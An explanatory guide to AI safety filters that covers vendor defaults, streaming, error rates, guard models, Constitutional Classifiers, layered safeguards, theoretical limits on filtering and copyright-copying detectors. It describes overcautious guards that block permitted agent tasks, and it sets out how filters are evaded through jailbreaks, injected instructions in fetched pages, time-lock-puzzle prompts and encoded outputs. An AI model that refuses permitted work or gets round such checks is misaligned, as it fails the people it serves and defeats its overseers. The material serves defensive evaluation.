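In June 2026, Google Cloud gave two different defaults for its configurable filters on the same page. It described the filters as off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onward in a list of thresholds, but still marked `BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE` as the default in a template for writing requests. Both statements were still there in July. A developer who relied on the template and omitted the setting would have had no configurable filter.

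The template appears to be out of date. Ahmed and Iyer described the filters as off by default in February 2025, and the console's default is also off. By late October 2026, Google's *Safety settings* listed "Off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models. This should include Gemini 4 Argon, since Google lists it among the models that accept these settings and makes no exception for it. The default for older models was Medium, which Google's older instructions, *Understand and use safety settings*, still described as the default in May 2026.

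Google attributes the change to the model's "inherent safety". It says that the default behaviour suits most uses and that developers should adjust the settings only if their application consistently needs it. The default leaves the everyday harm categories to the model's own training, which jailbreaks try to defeat. That may be enough for ordinary conversations, since a well-trained model rarely produces abuse unprompted. Google Cloud's safety guide recommends the default settings for workflows "where no malicious input is expected", and configurable filters as a basic level of safety for applications that face users. On that advice, a retailer with a public support assistant should turn the filters on.

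Developers also have to set each category separately. If the retailer sets a threshold only for hate speech, the other three filters stay off. `OFF` returns no scores either, so the retailer couldn't check its logs for what a filter would have blocked. `BLOCK_NONE` returns scores, but Google Cloud restricts it to certain customers for its generally available models. The nearest alternative is `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH`, which blocks the least of the remaining settings that return scores.

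Google ties each version of the configurable filter to a version of the model. It doesn't update the filter for a model it has already released, but a new model may come with a different version of the filter. The retailer should repeat its filter tests whenever it changes models, even if its settings stay the same.

### Defaults at other vendors

Microsoft, by contrast, blocks hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm by default in both prompts and responses for the OpenAI models it sells through Azure, its cloud service. It also checks prompts for jailbreaks and responses for protected text and code. Any customer can change the thresholds of the four harm filters, but only customers with Microsoft's approval can turn them off.

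Microsoft's threshold is based on severity alone, and the default is medium. Under its published definitions, "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" is safe, despite its vocabulary. Historical references to the Holocaust that don't endorse it count as medium violence, but the safe level also covers history, so a museum with a history assistant would have to test which level its answers fall under.

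Microsoft's overview of the system calls the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high threshold "most restrictive". This seems backwards, because a low threshold flags everything from low severity upwards and so blocks the most.

An agent's own filter settings completely replace those of the underlying model. If the retailer sets strict filters on the model but gives its agent a custom set that checks only the customer's message and the final answer, Microsoft's filters won't check the web pages the agent fetches, including the one with the hidden instruction. Microsoft does offer a check for fetched content, in preview, but the retailer's custom set doesn't include it.

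On Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, a developer creates a set of filters called a guardrail and names it in each request to apply it. The guardrail's identifier is optional in AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration*, so a request that doesn't name a guardrail presumably runs without one.

OpenAI also provides moderation scores only when the developer requests them. The developer can send text to the moderation classifier separately, or request scores in the same call that generates a response. Vaughan (2026), in *Inline Moderation Scores in the Responses API*, dates the second option to 4 June 2026. Neither option blocks anything. OpenAI describes the scores as signals for the application's own policy, and warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. The classifier can also fail and return an error instead of scores. An application that checks only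 for a positive flag would then let the response through, so the developer has to decide in advance whether a failed check should count as a block.

Unlike Google, OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service. A threshold that the retailer chose in June may therefore block more or fewer responses in December.

OpenAI runs some checks that developers don't request. Its *Safety checks* describes classifiers, introduced with GPT-5, that look for hazardous information, and the company applies additional checks to biological and cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the company's classifiers for policy violations can stop a response from Claude 4 and later models partway through. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all keep control of some filters for severe harms or breaches of their policies. Google and OpenAI leave most decisions about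 insults and sexual content to the customer, while Microsoft turns its filters on by default. Filter settings can affect a vendor's promise to cover legal claims, so a customer should check its contract before loosening them.

### Guard models that developers run themselves

Developers can also run their own classifier, often called a guard model, alongside any vendor's model. NVIDIA, for example, offers NemoGuard, an 8-billion-parameter content safety model. The developer pays for the computing power but controls when the classifier changes, and can keep it after switching to a different main model.

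Some guard models have fixed categories. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy along with the text to check, and returns a decision with its reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. The retailer could write a policy against promising refunds above a certain amount, a rule that fits none of Gemini's four categories, and change the amount the next day without retraining the model. The reasoning would help staff see why the model had blocked an answer.

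Google Cloud suggests a similar arrangement using Gemini itself. The application sends the response to a second, cheaper Gemini model and instructs it to check whether the response meets the retailer's policies. This costs more and takes longer than a built-in filter, and it is vulnerable to prompt injection because the guard model receives its policy and the suspect text in the same prompt.

### Streaming

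Many applications stream a response, displaying each piece as the model produces it. Customers like this because they can start reading almost immediately, but it makes filtering harder. The application can either hold the text back until the filter has checked it, which causes a delay, or display it first and risk the customer reading something harmful before the filter blocks it.

Suppose the support assistant writes a 400-token answer at 50 tokens per second, and tokens 120 to 150 form an abusive sentence. If the application waits for the whole answer, the customer looks at an empty box for eight seconds. It could instead check the answer in chunks of 200 tokens, NVIDIA's default size, and hold each chunk until the check is complete. The customer would wait four seconds, plus the checking time, and would not see the abusive sentence. With NVIDIA's default setting, which sends tokens immediately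 and checks them in parallel, the customer sees text almost at once. But the complete abusive sentence is on the screen after three seconds, and the filter doesn't start checking until the chunk is full, a second later.

Smaller chunks reduce the delay but give the filter less context. "Mix the two together" is harmless in a recipe but dangerous after the names of two cleaning products, and a filter that receives only the last few words cannot distinguish the two cases. NVIDIA's software therefore repeats 50 tokens of earlier text with each new chunk. Bedrock's agents apply a guardrail every 50 characters (about ten words) by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026).

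Amazon and Microsoft both check text before showing it by default, but customers can choose to show it first and check it afterwards. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that in this faster mode, users may see inappropriate text before the scan finishes and the guardrail blocks the rest. Amazon can't mask personal data in this mode because the data may already be on the user's screen. Microsoft says its faster mode adds no delay, but its warnings can arrive up to about 1,000 characters late.

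OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only after the complete response, so a developer who relies on them has to choose between streaming the answer and checking it before display. OpenAI says it may hold back the stream for suspicious users while it runs further checks, and if the response fails them, the user receives no tokens. Some of its cybersecurity checks can instead return an error in the middle of a stream. The application then has a partial answer on the screen and has to remove it or explain why it stopped.

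The delay matters much less when no one is waiting to read the response. If the assistant's output goes to a database or an email queue, the application should check the complete response before acting on it, because a sent email is harder to undo than text in a chat window.

### System instructions steer and filters check

A safety filter checks the text a model produces but doesn't influence how the model writes it. System instructions can cover many of the same subjects, but they only guide the writing.

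Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* says that in Google's tests, well-written instructions were often more effective than filters at producing safe output. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible for ordinary use, because an instruction can lead the model to write an acceptable answer when a filter would leave the customer with none. Instructions can also be much more specific. Ahmed and Iyer point out that a developer can define nudity for a particular culture, list exceptions, and rewrite an instruction that has made the model too cautious.

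Google's sample instructions for an online retailer allow the assistant to discuss the company's story, its catalogue, shipping and returns. They ban a long list of subjects, including politics, vaccines, public safety and self-harm, and give the assistant a fixed refusal, "I am unable to help with this request." A retailer would want to edit this list. The ban on public safety could stop the assistant from answering a question about a recalled heater, and a customer who mentions self-harm should get a better response than the fixed refusal.

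Ahmed and Iyer recommend using both filters and instructions, since instructions are more vulnerable to jailbreaks and complicated ones can lower the quality of answers. When a filter blocks a response, the retailer's software receives a distinct stop code, which the retailer can count and investigate. But when the model declines because of an instruction, the software receives the refusal as ordinary text with the code `STOP`, just like an answer about delivery times.

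## How often are safety filters wrong, and can they be made reliable?

Every safety filter lets some harmful responses through and blocks some harmless ones. The error rates vary with the filter, the subject, the language and the test. Because harmful responses are usually rare, most of the responses a filter blocks can be harmless even when its error rates are low.

### Recall, false positives and precision

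Recall is the share of harmful responses that a filter blocks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it blocks. Precision is the share of blocked responses that are harmful.

Suppose the retailer's support assistant writes 1,000,000 responses, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the filter has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The filter catches 950 harmful responses and misses 50. It also blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990. Its precision is 950 / (950 + 9,990), or about 9%, so it blocks more than ten harmless responses for every harmful one.

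Precision is low because the base rate, the share of responses that are harmful, is low. If half of the million responses were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of 99%.

The retailer can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. The rates in this table are invented, but they follow the usual pattern:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses blocked | Precision |
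|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44% |

The best row depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A shop whose filter occasionally misses a rude sentence might prefer the high threshold, since blocking an answer can lose a sale. For instructions on making a weapon, one miss could do more harm than thousands of needless refusals. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier.

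Published precision figures can mislead because test sets often contain a much higher share of harmful prompts than real traffic. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a guard model with 99.03% precision, 96.70% recall and a 9.05% false positive rate on WildJailbreak, a public set of test prompts. These figures imply that about 90% of the test prompts were harmful. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, only about 1% of the prompts the model flagged would be harmful. The model would presumably block fewer of a retailer's ordinary delivery questions, because the harmless prompts in this test resemble harmful ones. A retailer choosing a filter should still measure the false positive rate on its own conversations.

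### Guard models under test

The same guard model can look too strict in one test and too lenient in another. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models on prompts, on the reasoning models write before they answer, and on final responses. Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models had much higher false positive rates than miss rates in every setting. But when *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models on 1,097 jailbreak prompts, 34% got past Llama Guard 2 and 79% got past the smallest ShieldGemma. Both results could be right, since a model may overreact to alarming words in harmless questions and still miss harmful requests that avoid them. Filters generally do worse when people deliberately disguise harmful requests or split them into innocent-looking parts than when the text is plainly harmful.

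Over-blocking directly reduces how many safe tasks an AI agent completes. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested this with agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. Without a guard, one agent completed 61.87% of the safe tasks. With a guard model that wrongly flagged 2.68% of the tasks, it completed 59.20%. With a different guard, which checked the agent's plans and wrongly flagged 26.76%, it completed 45.15%.

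Adjusting a filter's threshold won't help it detect a harm it has no category for. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compared three moderation systems with human judgements of AI-generated images. OpenAI's system was right 98.2% of the time when it flagged an image as sexual and 93.7% of the time when it flagged one as violent. But the systems also had serious gaps in detection at every threshold, so the paper treats their flags as a lower bound on the true amount of harm. Neither OpenAI's system nor ShieldGemma had a specific category for hate speech or stereotypes in images.

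Testing a filter and a model together can also give the filter too much credit, because the model might have refused without it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) counted a refusal as the filter's only if it exactly matched the filter's fixed message. The filter's share of all refusals ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on what the test gave it to read. In the setting that the paper considers honest, the filter produced fewer than half of the refusals. A developer can measure what the filter adds by running the same prompts with it switched off.

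### Languages and dialects

A filter that works well on standard English may do worse on other text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how multilingual guard models can learn in training to give text a higher harm score just because it is in a non-Latin script. The developers wrote training data to counter this and tested their model on about 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses in 17 languages. They reported false positives and misses separately for each language. Overall rates could look respectable even if a filter blocked too much Arabic and too little Czech.

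Models aren't always safest in English, though. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages, collecting 1.9 million responses. Twenty-two configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. The study measured the models' own safety training, so its results may not apply to separate filters. Severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme results, so a translated test set can make a safeguard look better or worse than it is.

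Researchers have known about dialect errors for longer. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews this work, including a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues of widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were in African American English. Part of the cause was how people had labelled the training data. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them its likely dialect.

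Newer filters can have the same problem. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested whether filters for image-generation prompts react to dialect itself or just to unfamiliar spelling. It compared standard prompts rewritten in several dialects with versions containing a comparable amount of typing errors. The typing errors had almost no effect on the filters' accuracy, but dialect grammar often changed it substantially. Indian English was an exception, with almost no gap in accuracy, so the filters weren't reacting to every departure from standard English.

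Changing a filter's threshold doesn't make it treat groups equally. *How AI Fails* (2025) examined an older toxicity classifier with adjustable sensitivity and found that, at every setting, it blocked one group more often than another for saying the same thing in a different dialect. A retailer with customers in several countries should therefore measure false positives separately for each group. This applies to commercial services too, since *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five and found that they blocked both too much and too little when text concerned particular groups.

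### Disagreement over what counts as harmful

Recall and precision depend on labels that mark which texts are harmful, and the people or models that supply those labels disagree. Some of a filter's apparent errors are therefore errors in the labels, so HaloGuard's developers reported their results twice, once with the original benchmark labels and once with cleaned labels.

Models can disagree even when they receive the same written policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested several models on a moderation policy with 177 rules. They usually reached the same decision, and making the instructions more or less detailed changed only 4% to 5% of decisions. The models relied on a small part of the policy. Gemma 4, for example, never cited 50.3% of the rules.

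When two models disagreed about a post, they also tended to cite different rules. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5, the correlation between how often each model cited each rule was 0.87 when they agreed on the decision and 0.48 when they disagreed. Two of the paper's authors reviewed the disagreements. In one case, one reviewer found both models' answers acceptable and the other preferred Gemma's, whereas a benchmark would have counted one of the models as wrong.

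So a filter's published error rate doesn't show a retailer how often the filter's decisions will break the retailer's own rules. The retailer would probably learn more by testing the filter on a few hundred of its own conversations, labelled by staff who know those rules. If two staff members often disagree about the labels, the retailer should clarify the rules before blaming the filter.

### Constitutional Classifiers

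Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best evidence that a filter can be hard to evade without blocking many harmless requests. In the published tests, they cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates the training examples from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what the model may and may not discuss.

The first version was effective but expensive. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

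*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared an updated version of that design with three successors. Testers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight weapons questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost, first row = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
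|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The second system classifies each response together with its prompt, because some harmful responses look harmless on their own. This roughly halved the rate of vulnerabilities but took 50% more compute.

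The third system reduces computation with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't block anyone, so Anthropic could set that stage to flag about 10% of traffic.

The first stage of the final system is a probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the protected model's internal values as the model generates text. The model has already computed those values, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier needs 8 billion. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two raw scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight.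 If the system in the first row needed about as much computation as the original, the final one would add only about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

The evidence that the last system is the hardest to evade is weaker than the evidence for its lower cost. At the rate vulnerabilities were found in the first system, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between rounds. Still, nobody in about 1,700 hours of testing found a method that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the paid programme found such methods for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

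When Anthropic ran the final system on a month of real Claude traffic, the refusal rate was only 0.05%, or 500 in every million. Even if every one of those refusals were a mistake, the total would be about a twentieth of the 9,990 false positives in the retailer's example. Most of the improvement on the original 0.38% came before the new designs, however, because the updated version of the old design already refused only 0.073%.

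A retailer can't build this system itself, because the probe needs access to the model's internal values, which companies such as Anthropic don't give to customers. People also largely agree on what counts as instructions for a nerve agent, which probably helps. They agree much less about harassment, so a harassment filter might not reach the same rates even with the same technique.

### Do two filters make a reliable one?

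Adding a second filter helps most when the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 5% of harmful responses, and the application blocks a response if either filter flags it. If their errors are independent, both miss the same response 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so only about two or three of the retailer's 1,000 harmful responses get through. If they miss exactly the same responses, 50 get through, the same as with one filter.

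Adding a second filter increases false positives. If each of the two filters wrongly blocks 1% of harmless responses and their errors are independent, together they block 1.99%, or about 19,900 of the 999,000 harmless responses. Precision falls from 9% to about 5%.

The application could instead block only when both filters flag a response. If their errors were independent, recall would fall to about 90%, but false positives would drop from 9,990 to about 100, and precision would rise to about 90%. A cascade benefits in a similar way, which is why Anthropic can tolerate a first stage that raises so many alarms. But anything the first stage misses never reaches the second.

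Real filters fall somewhere between independent and identical. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two filters that check the same input:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If both miss rates are 5%, the result is 0.25% when ρ is 0 and 5% when ρ is 1. When ρ is 0.43, the result is 2.3%, about nine times the result when ρ is 0.

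That correlation is realistic for two AI models doing the same job. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on 560 harmful actions by AI agents and measured how often different checks missed the same ones. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. Across all pairs of judges, the median correlation was 0.43 under the stricter of Yang's two scoring rules. Pairing a judge with a set of fixed rules worked better. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and the judge missed 10.5%, but both missed the same action only 1.3% of the time, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

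Nobody in Yang's test adapted their behaviour to get past the checks, and the overlap in failures may be larger when someone does. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around an open model, knowing how each one worked. No pair of safeguards failed independently. Within the precision of the test, the failures of any two safeguards overlapped as much as the results of two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguard. Much of this overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others.

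The seven safeguards together also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the 60% predicted from their individual rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set each adjustable safeguard to block 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions. The test prompts resembled harmful ones, so 83% isn't an estimate of how often a shop's customers would be refused, but it illustrates how badly a setting chosen on one kind of text can work on another.

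Some arguments for adding layers assume that the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) multiplies 1% chances of failure to reach a total of one in ten billion, and states this assumption. *SAGE* (2026) warns that layers fail together when they share training data, an underlying model, definitions of harm or infrastructure. A retailer that already uses one AI classifier would probably gain more from an allow-list for links than from a second classifier built on a similar model. Anthropic's results support this, because the probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other.

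### Can any filter judge meaning perfectly?

Better training can lower error rates, but some theoretical results limit what any filter can guarantee. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes two arguments about filters that classify text by its meaning.

One argument that safety filters can't be made perfectly reliable relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. It shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Models can write programs, and by this theorem no filter can correctly sort every possible program into harmful and harmless. The theorem is proven, but Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory and doesn't strictly apply to real ones. It also doesn't rule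 out a filter that is right about most programs, or one that blocks every program it can't verify and so blocks some harmless ones too.

The other argument does cover responses of limited length. It assumes that a model can transform its output in any way a user describes, for example by encrypting it, and that the transformed text counts as harmful if the user can turn it back into something harmful.

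Suppose a filter permits the sentence "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday" and forbids some dangerous instructions. A user could have told the model to write that sentence as a code for those instructions. A filter that receives only the response can't rule this out, so under the second assumption it has to forbid the sentence. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so the filter must either forbid everything or permit everything.

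The assumption about the model is more plausible than it was in 2023, because many models can now run code to apply a transformation exactly. It can't hold for every transformation, since most are too complicated to describe in a prompt, but a few simple ones may be enough. The assumption about harm is very strict, because it counts a text as harmful if any user might be able to decode it. A retailer that wants to stop most abuse doesn't need that standard. Glukhov and colleagues note that their proof doesn't strictly apply to filters that receive the prompt along with the response, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do.

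### Can a weaker filter guard a stronger model?

Ball and colleagues proved a different limit, first in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) and then in their 2026 paper. Their main theorem concerns filters that check prompts, and it has four premises:

- The filter does much less computation than the model it protects.
- The filter has no access to the model's internal values.
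- Harmless prompts vary enough for someone to hide a message in the choice of words.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working at once.

In the best-known time-lock puzzle, the solver squares a number many times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number *n*. With *n* = 77, starting from 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The puzzle's creator has a shortcut because they know that 77 = 7 × 11. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The creator divides 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder, 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16 in one step. Real puzzles use an *n* so large that other people shouldn't be able to find its factors.

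The proof uses such a puzzle to lock a harmful instruction and makes the result look like random numbers. A program then uses those numbers to choose the words of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to recover the numbers, solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. The filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one without solving the puzzle, which it doesn't have time to do.

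The premise about computation fits most current guard models. Ball and colleagues' example, Llama Guard 4, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. The premise about internal values doesn't fit Anthropic's probe, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to that system.

The premise about puzzles became less certain in late 2026, at least for the version based on squaring. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement didn't name the affected systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA. Like the squaring puzzle, RSA depends on the difficulty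 of factoring large numbers. A filter that could factor them with little computation could use the creator's shortcut to open the puzzle.

The theorem would still hold if that puzzle were broken, because it needs only one kind of time-lock puzzle to exist. Researchers have built others from lattices, a different area of mathematics. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attacks on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and that some of Anthropic's results strengthen the theoretical basis of those systems. This is encouraging for the lattice-based puzzles, although they rely on their own version of the assumption and CIRG didn't assess them.

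Ball and colleagues proved that for any filter of this kind, there are models it can't protect, and they built one such model, designed to recognise and solve the puzzles. This is also a narrower claim than the headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), which suggests that every protected model is vulnerable. Ball and colleagues argue that the result still matters, because a filter imposed from outside should work whatever model is behind it. The jailbreak prompts that got past Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma show that those filters are weak, but not that commercial models behave like the one in the proof.

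A second theorem covers filters that receive both the prompt and the response, and it holds even if the filter does more computation than the model. The difficulty here is judging harm, because the proof assumes that neither the model nor the filter has access to the measure of harm, and that computing it may take far more time than either has. That assumption could fit a business plan whose unfair effects emerge only years later, but not an insult or a stolen card number. Ball and colleagues say output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

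These results still allow several kinds of protection. A provider can use as much computation for checking as for answering, or use the model's internal values, which Ball and colleagues argue government auditors should also be able to access. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls, which limit what an untrusted user or document can cause a system to do, whatever the text means. They also describe restricting a model to responses that people have approved in advance. In theory, a user could get around this restriction by agreeing with the model on a code in which two approved replies stand for 0 and 1, then asking a long series of questions. For a shop's refund decisions, the restriction would still be strong protection, because the assistant could choose the wrong approved reply but couldn't write an abusive one.

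## Can a filter tell when a model is copying?

A copying detector can identify responses that share a long passage with text in its index. If it looks only for exact matches, it misses copies with small changes in wording, and no detector can find copies of text that isn't in its index. It also can't determine whether the copying was lawful. Google calls its detector a citation filter. Microsoft calls its version protected material detection, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, builds a similar check into its coding assistant, Copilot.

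### Memorisation and extraction

Models learn mostly general patterns from their training data, but they also memorise some passages, encoding the specific wording in their weights. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which happens when a model outputs the memorised text. A model can memorise a passage that no user ever sees. An output that matches a book isn't always evidence of memorisation. If a customer pastes the first line of a novel into the chat and asks the support assistant to repeat it, the assistant can copy the line from the prompt without having memorised it.

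To test for memorisation, researchers usually give a model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the original words. The probability of an exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Even if a model gave every correct token a 90% chance, it would reproduce 50 tokens in a row only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of the time, and ordinary prose is much less predictable. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, checked this with a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most predictable 50-token passage had about a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being reproduced. A model that reproduces a 50-token passage of ordinary prose once in a thousand attempts has therefore almost certainly memorised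 it.

The length of the match matters because short phrases recur by chance. The usual minimum in research is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper criticises a recent paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, for counting runs of only five words, such as "two cups on the table". It reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. But it pooled matches from roughly 100 times as much generated text as the book contained, and its prompts included detailed plot summaries that could reveal some of the wording. Cooper accepts the paper's much longer matches as genuine.

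### How much do models memorise?

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but there were large exceptions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Passages it would reproduce at least half the time covered 43% of the Harry Potter book, compared with 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author sued Meta. The researchers also got the model to regenerate the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words, and the result scored 0.992 out of 1 for similarity to the original.

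The same model had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, an average that hides these exceptions. Famous passages seem more likely to be memorised, probably because they appear many times in the training data. A retailer's assistant is therefore more likely to reproduce a well-known lyric than a paragraph from a rival's obscure catalogue.

These results come from models that continue a text, not chatbots, so they don't show how often a support assistant would copy in normal use. Researchers have also obtained long memorised passages from commercial AI products, including some with safeguards against copying.

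### Searching an index

To build a detector, a developer collects the text to protect, splits it into overlapping sequences of a fixed length and stores them in an index. The detector splits each response in the same way and looks up every sequence in the index. If it finds a match, the response shares a passage at least as long as one sequence with some of the protected text.

Suppose the index contains this sentence from a rival's catalogue, and the detector looks for sequences of six words:

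> This oak armchair brings the warmth of a country kitchen into any room.

The sentence has 13 words and so contains eight sequences, starting with "This oak armchair brings the warmth" and "oak armchair brings the warmth of". If the model copies the sentence exactly into one of the retailer's product descriptions, all eight match. But the model might write this instead:

> This oak chair brings the warmth of a farmhouse kitchen into any room.

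Eleven of the 13 words are the same, but the detector finds nothing because the longest unbroken run, "brings the warmth of a", has only five. A five-word minimum would catch this version, but it would also flag phrases like "free delivery on all orders". Longer minimums reduce such false alarms but make it easier for a copy with small changes to avoid detection. A 37-word minimum misses a copy that differs from the original by one word in every 37.

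Storing all the sequences can take a lot of space. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a Bloom filter, which stores a compact trace of each sequence instead of the text. The filter starts as a long row of zeros. For each sequence in the index, a set of formulas picks several positions in the row, and the software changes those positions to 1. To check a new sequence, the software uses the same formulas to find its positions. The sequence isn't in the index if any of them is still 0, and it probably is if they are all 1, although other sequences may have set those positions by coincidence. The detector therefore never misses an indexed sequence, but it occasionally flags one that isn't in the index. For a training set of about 800 gigabytes, a filter that covered only repeated sequences took up 1.6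 gigabytes.

When a detector finds a match, the application can block the response or show it with the source. A Bloom filter allows only blocking, because it keeps no record of where a sequence came from. The application can name a source only if the index also stores each document's address and, for code, its licence.

### Gemini's citation filter

Google's filter can stop the response with the code `RECITATION`, or Gemini can cite the web page it has quoted. Google Cloud doesn't explain when each happens, what the filter compares responses with, or how long a match has to be. A retailer therefore can't predict which quotations the filter will allow, and has to test the kinds of text it plans to generate.

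If a request for a product description keeps returning `RECITATION`, changing the prompt would probably work better than resending it. The retailer could, for example, supply its own facts about the armchair.

When several web pages contain the same text, Gemini tries to cite a popular one. Citations of code may also mention an open-source licence, but Google Cloud leaves compliance to the customer. Some licences require only credit, while others, such as the GPL, require anyone who distributes a program containing the code to offer the program's source code under the same licence. If an application discards the citation data, its developers lose the warning that a licence may apply. These citations mark text that the model has reproduced, whereas grounding attaches citations to sources that the application supplied.

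### Microsoft's and GitHub's detectors

Microsoft and GitHub publish more about what they look for:

| Detector | Index | Length that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini citation filter | Not described | Not given | Stops the response or cites a page |
| Microsoft, text | Song lyrics, news, recipes and webmd.com | Lyrics: more than 11 words. News and webmd.com: more than 200 characters. Recipe prose: 40 characters or more | True or false |
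| Microsoft, code | GitHub repositories up to 6 April 2023 | Not given | Licence and addresses of matching code |
| GitHub Copilot | All public repositories on GitHub.com | About 150 characters | Discards the suggestion, or gives licence and addresses |

Microsoft says its detector covers "selected web content", but defines this as only the health site webmd.com. None of the detector's four categories covers novels or a rival's catalogue, even though Microsoft gives the example of a marketing agency using it to avoid publishing excerpts from books. The recipe category follows copyright law fairly closely. It accepts matching lists of ingredients and basic instructions, which have little or no protection, but not matching personal anecdotes.

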